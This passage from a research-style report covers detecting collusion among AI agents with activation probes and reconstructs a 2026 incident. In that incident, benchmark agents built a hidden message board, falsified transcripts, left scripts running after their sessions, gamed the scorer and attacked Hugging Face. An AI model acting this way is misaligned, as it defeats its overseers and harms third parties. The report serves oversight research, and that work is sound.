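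For systems that need strict oversight, Liu recommends a mixed message, with a short readable statement for people and a cache for the next agent. Liu adds that the two must be bound together cryptographically and in meaning. Signatures can provide the cryptographic binding, but none of these methods ensures that the statement and the cache agree. In Brito and Baquero's latent runs, the coordinator answered from the caches, so the statements a reviewer read did not determine the result. An auditor can test for this by pairing a statement that reports the March payment with a cache from an unpaid invoice. If the writing agent recommends payment, it is following the cache, and monitoring the statements gives little protection.

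## Reading several agents' activations to detect hidden coordination

Readable messages can also mislead a reviewer when agents communicate only in text. Two agents might agree that a question about delivery dates means "let this invoice through", and every message would still look harmless. An operator who runs the models can look for such coordination in their activations while the agents exchange messages.

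Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, try to detect collusion from agents' activations. They define a group of two or more agents as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take an action that the operator counts as harmful. A stricter definition also requires that the agents would not have taken the action without the communication. They set that condition aside because checking it means rerunning the system with messages removed.

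### One score per agent

The first step is to train a probe on agents whose roles are known. Rose and colleagues record activations at the last token of an agent's public response, in the middle layers of the model (layers 26 to 30 of 64 for Qwen3-32B). They put the numbers on a common scale and fit a logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weighted sum that best separates two classes, here colluding and honest agents. The weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction d among the activations. Each new agent j then gets the score

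s_j = z_j · d

where z_j is the agent's list of activations and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles those of the colluders in training.

A high score from one agent is weak evidence of collusion in a run, because the scores are noisy and the chance that at least one honest agent scores high grows with the number of agents. The auditor also doesn't know which agents might be colluding, or how many, and so needs a rule that combines all the scores into one number for the run.

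### Combining the scores

If the auditor knew which agents might collude and how much collusion would raise their scores, the best rule would use a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed scores if those agents collude, divided by the probability of the same scores if nobody does. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects more cases.

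When the group is unknown, the auditor can use the generalised likelihood ratio, which considers every possible group and every size of effect and keeps the combination that fits the scores best:

Λ(s) = [max over G and δ of p(s | group G colludes with effect δ)] / p(s | nobody colludes)

Here, s is the list of scores, G is any group of two or more agents, and δ is the amount by which collusion raises a member's score. The auditor raises an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare.

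The formula becomes simple if honest scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and if collusion adds the same δ to every member's score. The best-fitting δ is then the group's average score m, as long as m is positive, and

log Λ(s) = max over G of (k × m²) / 2

where k is the number of agents in the group. For any given k, the best-fitting group consists of the k agents with the highest scores.

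Suppose the invoice pipeline now has five agents, and some may be coordinating to get a supplier's duplicate invoices paid. The scores from these two runs are invented.

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Email | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Orchestrating | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Checking | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Highest score | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Average score | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the auditor accepts false alarms in 5% of honest runs, the threshold is 2.32 for the highest score and 0.74 for the average. Using the highest score flags only run 1, while using the average flags only run 2.

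The generalised likelihood ratio adapts to the size of the group. In run 1 the best-fitting group is the ledger and email agents, with a value of 2 × 1.55² / 2 = 2.40. In run 2 it is every agent except the writing agent, with a value of 4 × 1.275² / 2 = 3.25. But five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and searching all of them makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. The auditor must therefore set a higher threshold than for a single known group, and so misses some cases that a rule designed for that group would detect.

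The two simpler rules also have different strengths. The table shows how often each would detect collusion at the thresholds above.

| Effect of collusion on the five scores | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score rises by 3 | 76% | 38% |
| Four agents' scores rise by 1 | 33% | 56% |

The better rule depends on how many agents show the signal and how strongly, and the auditor usually knows neither. Rose and colleagues think it likely that no rule is best in every case, but do not prove it. They point out a similar trade-off over time. If agents collude rarely but leave a strong signal, the auditor should look at an agent's highest score in any round. If the signal is weak but constant, adding up the scores across rounds works better.

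They therefore compared five rules on groups of four agents:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a small classifier that uses the Deception Split along with the mean, range and variance of the scores.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their full activations and trains a classifier on the result.
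- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are both forms of the generalised likelihood ratio. Peak Suspicion follows from assuming that a single agent's score rises above a known honest level. Deception Split follows from assuming that two of the four scores rise and that the honest level is unknown. Because Deception Split measures only differences between agents, it would miss a rise shared by all four.

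### NARCBench: committees, pipelines and a card game

Rose and colleagues use the name HELIOS for the whole procedure of scoring agents, combining the scores and testing the result. They built a benchmark called NARCBench to test it.

Its training set has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In one scenario, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients gets a liver. In the collusion run, two members have secret instructions to favour the patient with the weaker case because a major financial donor wants it, and they can plan in a private channel before the meeting. In the control run, all four are honest. The researchers kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the 50.

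The first test set has six other types of scenario: code review, stock recommendations, a software build-and-release pipeline, a shared knowledge base, a research report and a news story. Each type has six versions, each run once with collusion and once without, for 72 runs. In the software pipeline, one agent writes code with a hidden flaw and another writes tests that avoid it, so each piece of work looks competent on its own.

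The second test set is a blackjack game with four players. One colluder tracks which cards have been dealt, and a partner bets more when the remaining cards favour the players. They agree on a code in private, then hide the count in ordinary table talk. In one session, a question meant a bad count, a plain statement a neutral one, and an enthusiastic remark a good one. There were 20 sessions with collusion, each with a new code, and 20 without. The codes worked to some extent, as the correlation between bets and the count averaged 0.42 for the betting partner and was close to zero for everyone else.

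The experiments used four open-weight models released in 2024 or 2025. For each model, Rose and colleagues trained a probe on the committee runs and applied it unchanged to the other scenarios. They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

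| Model | Card game, best rule | Card game, worst rule | Six other types, best rule | Six other types, worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

In the card game, the best rule for each model separated the runs almost perfectly. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, which an auditor of a live system cannot do. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99, while the other four rules scored 0.40 to 0.77. On the six other types, Activation Alignment was the best rule for GPT-OSS-20B but the worst for the other three models.

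A more flexible probe did not help. A small neural network scored 0.56 on Qwen3-32B, averaged over the five rules and all the unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression.

The software pipeline is the test closest to a working business pipeline, because each agent hands its work to the next. In this test, the five rules scored between 0.84 and 0.96 on Llama-3.1-70B but between 0.28 and 0.73 on Qwen3-32B. The Qwen scores come from very few runs, since only four of the six collusion runs passed the researchers' check that the agents had coordinated.

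Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, the rules scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on the six types, although they remained almost perfect on the card game. Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 with four agents to 0.51 with eight. This may be partly because, with more honest agents, it is more likely that one of them gets a high score by chance.

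### What a reader of the transcripts could detect

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to judge the card games from the table talk. The table shows how many of the 20 collusion sessions and 20 control sessions each judge called suspicious.

| Judge and what it was given | Collusion sessions flagged | Control sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
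| Qwen3-32B, description and card-game examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, committee examples | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description and card-game examples | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, committee examples | 11 | 0 |

With only general instructions, neither judge could tell the collusion sessions from the others. Qwen flagged almost nothing and Claude flagged everything. Claude made no mistakes once it had a description of the scheme and examples of it, so the transcripts did contain enough information to identify the collusion. The probes' advantage is that they did not need examples from the card game. The fairest comparison is with the Claude judge that saw committee examples, since the probes also learned from those. That judge missed 9 of the 20 collusion sessions.

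An auditor who knew the cards and bets could also check whether anyone's bets followed the count. This would be a weak test over eight hands, since an honest player's bets can easily match the count by chance.

### From ranking runs to raising alarms

A monitor has to raise alarms at a fixed threshold, and AUROC does not measure how well it performs at any one threshold. On the six scenario types, the best rule for Llama-3.1-70B detected 38% of the collusion runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of control runs. If one run in a thousand involves collusion, 10,000 runs would produce about four correct alarms and 100 false ones. The 1% rate is itself uncertain, because 1% of the 36 control runs is less than one run, so the threshold allowed no false alarms among them.

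HELIOS can accumulate evidence over several rounds. The monitor converts each round's result into a factor that averages at most 1 when no agents are colluding, and multiplies the factors together. If it raises an alarm only when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. Seven rounds that each doubled the product would trigger the alarm. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method on a large scale.

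Thresholds can also fail when agents know they are being monitored. In a small test, Rose and colleagues told Qwen3-32B agents that they were being evaluated. The agents still colluded, and the AUROC of Deception Split across all the unfamiliar scenarios fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. According to Rose and colleagues, a later study by Das and colleagues found that the probes still ranked runs well when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, but that recall (the share of collusion runs detected) could drop sharply at a fixed threshold. This could happen if knowing about the monitor lowered every run's score by the same amount, which would preserve the ranking but leave fewer collusion runs above the old threshold. An auditor would have to recalibrate the threshold on runs in which the agents knew as much about the monitoring as they do in normal use.

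### Collusion without instructions

In every NARCBench collusion run, the colluders' secret instructions are still in their context when the researchers record the activations. The probe may therefore detect the instructions rather than the coordination that follows from them. Activation Alignment on the card game has a similar problem, because giving two players different instructions could make the four sets of activations less alike before anyone sends a signal.

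Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and gave all agents the same final prompt. They also trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did no better than chance. This rules out some faults in the recording procedure, but the first probe could still be detecting the secret instructions rather than collusion, because no honest agent had secret instructions. A better control would use agents that received the instructions and refused to collude. If these agents scored as high as the colluders, the probe would be detecting the instructions.

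Another test uses agents that nobody told to collude. Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough of it to check. Some agents accept the work anyway. The researchers counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three rules were at chance.

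Claude Sonnet 5 found mentions of the collusion in the agents' written justifications or reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The agents may have kept it secret, or there may have been none to mention. A round counted as collusion if just one agent accepted work it could not check, although the researchers' definition requires a group of at least two. They acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. It is therefore unclear whether the probes missed collusion or whether many of these rounds involved none.

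A second test, run with GPT-OSS-120B, imitated the message board from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, too few to judge the AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.74.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can find information that the model never uses (see the first section). If the collusion score is a by-product of the secret instructions, it may have nothing to do with how the agents coordinate. Two other 2026 studies tested whether information in a model's activations affected its behavior.

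Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a game where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a map drawn in text. They used probes to estimate which state of the game the activations represented. From the model's choices, they also inferred how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

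with both values calculated from the probes' estimate. Suppose a probe on the writing agent gives an 80% probability that the invoice is a duplicate, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Rejecting has an expected value of 0.8 and paying 0.2, so an agent that pays has a gap of 0.6. An agent that knew the truth would score 1, so the remaining loss of 0.2 comes from uncertainty and not from failing to act on the information.

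Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned, so its actions fitted the decoded information better after reasoning. Yet the probes became less accurate. On game states outside their training data, they identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

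The size of the gap is only a rough estimate because it depends on the inferred values. For states left out of the fitting, those values correctly predicted 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

Okcu and colleagues then edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could predict fairly well how settled the model was on an action. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole 12-token state with one from another decision redirected the action in 20.8% of cases. Editing the written reasoning was much more effective. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases even when it had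 given its original choice a probability of at least 95%.

Okcu and colleagues caution that the information may still affect the model's choices in ways these edits did not reach. The result means an auditor can't assume that editing a layer where a collusion probe works well would stop the collusion.

### Removing a direction while the game continues

Okcu and colleagues tested one decision at a time. In a multi-agent system, a changed action also affects what the other agents do next, so an effect may appear only after several rounds. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let the interaction continue after editing the activations.

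In the main experiment, pairs of small language models played ten-round games in which each player repeatedly chose between two actions. In some games, the players first exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages, which economists call cheap talk. Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

To look for an internal cause, Lorè and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They compared a model's activations after messages about mutual benefit with its activations after messages about self-interest. The average difference gave a direction d, which they removed each time the model chose an action:

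h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the model's hidden state, and d has length 1. The subtraction removes only the part of h that lies along d. The models wrote their messages without any editing, and both players saw each changed action in the history in later rounds.

Removing the direction at layer 22 of 28 raised switching in Qwen 2.5 7B from 6.0% to 70.0%. In Falcon 3 7B, removing it at layer 20 raised switching by 58 percentage points. Removing it at any tested layer up to layer 18 did not clearly increase switching in either model. Qwen remained confident in each choice, so the edit did not simply make it play at random.

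These results show that removing the component affected the course of the game. However, Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the removal with a random direction, so they cannot tell how much of the effect was specific to this direction. The two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the direction may represent the suggested action rather than the reasoning behind it.

A similar experiment on the NARCBench card game would show whether the colluders use the information the probe detects. The auditor would remove the collusion direction from the betting partner's activations before each bet and check whether the bets still followed the count. In a second set of sessions, the auditor would remove a random direction instead. If the bets stopped following the count only in the first set, the partner was probably using the information along the collusion direction.

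If the bets still followed the count, the probe could still be useful as an alarm, provided its signal reliably accompanied collusion. But a signal the agents do not need can disappear while they continue to collude, for example when the instructions change or there are none, so the auditor would have to keep testing the alarm on new cases.

### Who has the necessary access

All of these methods require access to the models' internals while the models run. A company that hosts open-weight models has this access, and outside evaluators sometimes get it before a model's release. A provider of closed models can run probes on them, but its API customers usually receive only text.

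Reading activations takes little storage or computation once the auditor has access. For Qwen3-32B, one token at one layer takes 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Recording one token per response takes far less storage than the caches in the previous section. Rose and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary processors. Removing a direction requires more control than reading, because the auditor has to change the activations partway through a run, which is best done on a test copy.

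Pipelines that combine models from different providers are harder to monitor. Each model needs its own probe, trained on examples of that model colluding. The providers could share the resulting scores if they put them on a common scale. Rules that compare full activations would be difficult to apply, since models represent information differently and often use vectors of different lengths.

If the invoice pipeline runs on closed models, the company would have to ask the provider to compute the scores and could not check them directly. But in some test cases it could secretly tell two of the agents to get a duplicate invoice paid, mix these cases with honest ones, and see whether the provider's scores distinguish the two kinds.

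## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: reconstructing what 1,200 agents told each other

In the experiments described so far, the researchers built the channel between the agents or knew where it was. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a channel nobody had planned and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then tried to reconstruct what the agents had told each other. METR published their audit as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

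### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the others. ExploitGym's developers did not mean to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

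The agents did share one service, a repository for installing software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the repository's cache, which keeps copies of files for reuse. It realised that it could leave messages there, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

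Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, but the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that it would. Hundreds of them therefore spent days looking for ways to fool such a check.

Some of the agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets,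 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

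On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how many other agents the search had missed.

They measured how much of the activity the transcripts covered on the second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. They found three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

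For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a broader selection rule and supplied 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. Allowing for overlap with the earlier transcripts, this brought the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' chains of thought.

The larger set let the investigators correct some mistakes. They had read "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, as the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. They also first learned on this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

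### From cache entries to authors and readers

The part of the cache that served as the main board held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix the agents used to mark messages. The investigators examined the other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

About 87% of the 1.2 million marked entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split large files into pieces. The investigators reassembled these into 5,855 files and counted about 63,000 separate messages. They decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer, so the audit does not establish what most of the shared files contained.

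The messages were short and hard to understand out of context, so the investigators traced them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Anyone could post under any name, but the tracing showed that each name usually belonged to one agent.

To estimate how complete the new set was, they again sampled 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had a model search every transcript for the point where an agent wrote each message. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section lost when the agent's sandbox reset. It could not find an author for the remaining message.

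METR concludes that agents in the dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, since 99 of the 100 sampled messages came from them. Parts of their transcripts are missing, so the dataset captures only a little over 90% of the board's activity. Taken alone, the sample is compatible with a true share as low as 94.6% for the first estimate and anywhere from 86% to 97% for the second (95% intervals, based on 99 and 93 messages out of 100). A separate estimate, based on how long resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample results.

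Sampling messages measures coverage only of agents that posted, so it would miss any agent that read the board without posting. The search for the board's address should have found most of these agents, but only if they were running ExploitGym tasks on one of the two models the search covered.

To connect writers with readers, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read in each context window of each transcript. Matching the two lists produced a database of about 110,000 messages with their context. That is more than the board contained, probably because many were failed attempts to post. The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. These ratings come close to measuring whether agents used the information, but they rely on a model's reading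 of the transcript rather than a swap test.

The history of personal mailboxes shows why an auditor needs both the board and the reasoning transcripts. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent created one and treated the idea in its reasoning as a new convention. About eight hours after that, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and decided to copy it. An auditor who saw only the board would probably conclude that the first mailbox started the custom. The transcripts suggest that the second agent invented it independently, so the first mailbox may have influenced nobody.

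### Putting the events in order

A message can only influence actions taken after it was written, so tracing influence requires accurate times. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within the time and computing power available.

The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by checking the system clock, and estimated the times of other steps from the number of steps in between. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the method places step 240 at 10:20. It treats every step as equally long, so one slow command can distort the estimates around it.

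They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions. The method had estimated half of these, and its estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the larger test mostly covers the stretches where estimating is easiest.

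An error of that size can reverse the apparent order of who learned from whom. According to the reconstructed times, at least three agents falsified tool results before the agent whose method later spread through the board. METR suggests that these earlier agents may not have publicised their methods well, but also that the times may be wrong. One act of tampering appeared to predate the board, which the investigators consider a mistake in the data or its classification.

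### Using a model to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of three million tokens contains about two million words, which would take a person more than 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

Their main tool was the classifier sweep. They described a behaviour, such as attempts to delete messages, and had the model search every context window for examples, explain each one and rate its importance. A second agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, and wrote a summary. They ran twelve sweeps over the full dataset. The count of 700 attackers was made by a model in one of these sweeps.

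The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data while drafting a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for tampering missed falsified results in the transcript of the agent that founded the board. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several sweeps, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

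GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Sol's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. In a second analysis, Sol said that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

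The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. This matters most for what the sweeps did not find. A person can check a quotation against the transcript, but the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depends on Sol reporting such cases when it saw them. Running another developer's model over a sample of the same transcripts would have provided a useful comparison.

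The agents' motives were also hard to determine. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR had Sol review the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and Sol classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an old transcript might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

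### Where the decision-relevant information sat

The agents exchanged information mainly through the package repository, although its purpose was to supply software. A diagram of the evaluation would have shown thousands of separate agents with no hand-offs between them. An auditor who used that diagram to set the audit's scope could have studied each agent's prompt and task without learning why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on the same morning.

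An operator can look for such channels before anything goes wrong by planting a unique phrase in one agent's sandbox and searching the other agents' transcripts for it. The operator can also give some agents private copies of the shared services and compare their behaviour with that of agents still using the shared ones. If only the agents using the shared services start working on the same projects, they are probably exchanging information through those services.

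A few agents directed much of the work on the board. The most prominent was a second agent named PHASEONE. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point worked on something that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

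These figures show how far the coordinator's instructions spread, but not whether the other agents needed them. Many agents were already working on the same problems before the coordinator assigned them, and it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Without it, other agents might have taken its place, like the duplicate source in the invoice example.

The attack probably started more because agents shared findings than because they followed orders. The proportion of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, Sol classified only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The PHASEONE coordinator sent some orders related to the attack but was not one of its leaders.

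Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, including all eleven that Sol had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. This was close to an accidental ablation of the coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. However, the drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents had also stopped and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

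Each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or exhausted its budget, but what it had learned often remained available because its posts stayed on the board. Some agents also left scripts that reported on the scorer after their runs had ended. One agent proposed this on 9 July, and others soon showed that it could work. The coordinator read their reports and assigned new agents to continue. On 11 July, one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this information to design better tests. The board also served as a memory for individual agents. After a reset erased part of its context, one agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember.

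Agents that had no part in the original work could also use material from the board. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used them to regain administrator access to the repository. An auditor who traced only live exchanges between agents would have missed this transfer, because the earlier agents had posted the material days before.

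Some of the relevant information may have been in the research model's weights. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the repository on 6 July, but the agents built a new one within about two days. OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while its agents could use an earlier board. The model may have learned to look for such channels. The founder's reasoning reads more like a fresh discovery, but a habit learned in training would not necessarily appear in a chain of thought. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this, because the investigators had no access to the model and the causes of its behaviour were out of scope.

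### Warnings before the attack

People at OpenAI had seen the message boards before the attack. OpenAI dates the first note between agents to 12 May, during training, when an agent asked whether others had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the repository caused an outage, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found, switched to a new copy of the repository and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

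OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the board's existence or of the significance of the agents' communication. The company therefore had the information, and some staff had acted on parts of it, but the people who could have kept the evaluations closed did not have it or did not see what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

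No agent alerted a human either, although a sweep of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Yet many agents wrote openly about what was happening. One wrote on finding the board, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A monitor that read the chains of thought as the agents wrote them could have reported the board on its first evening, if someone had told it to look for contact between agents.

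### What the record cannot show

Besides the main board, agents used other parts of the repository and exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. METR reports OpenAI's estimate that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication inside the repository. This matched the investigators' impression, though they did not check it carefully. Their own scans suggest that the outside channels carried only a small part of the total, but a small channel can still matter if it carried something important, such as a working credential.

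Agents also falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, recording commands they had not run or results they had not received. They wanted to deceive the scorer they believed would read the transcripts, which investigators later used as evidence. The falsified calls the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but successful falsification would be hard to detect.

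The message board had a similar weakness because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control of the system to edit or delete entries. The investigators saw failed attempts before 14 July to delete messages and think it unlikely that agents altered much, but they had no transcripts from the later days.

The investigators could not run the research model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers had no access either. This was the most serious gap for tracing influence, because the investigators could not replay the model's decisions with a message removed or swapped, or read its activations for signs of coordination. They could have run such tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the research model, which was trained for greater persistence.

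One exchange shows how much transcripts can reveal without a replay. An agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and decided not to send the email. The investigators could follow the information from one agent's reasoning, through the board, to another agent's decision. But the first agent had already raised the same concern before asking, so it might have held back even without the veto.

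### The terms of access

Shortly before the audit began, METR set out what such an investigation should include. The table compares its proposals, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access the investigators received.

| What METR had called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
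| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also set the audit's dates, asking for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives 26 June as the formal start date, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The audit therefore left out the message boards in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI handled the warnings.

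Critics said the result should not be called independent, because the company under investigation had chosen the period and approved the questions, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. They added that METR has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, since it depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident. Some also argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the coordination began.

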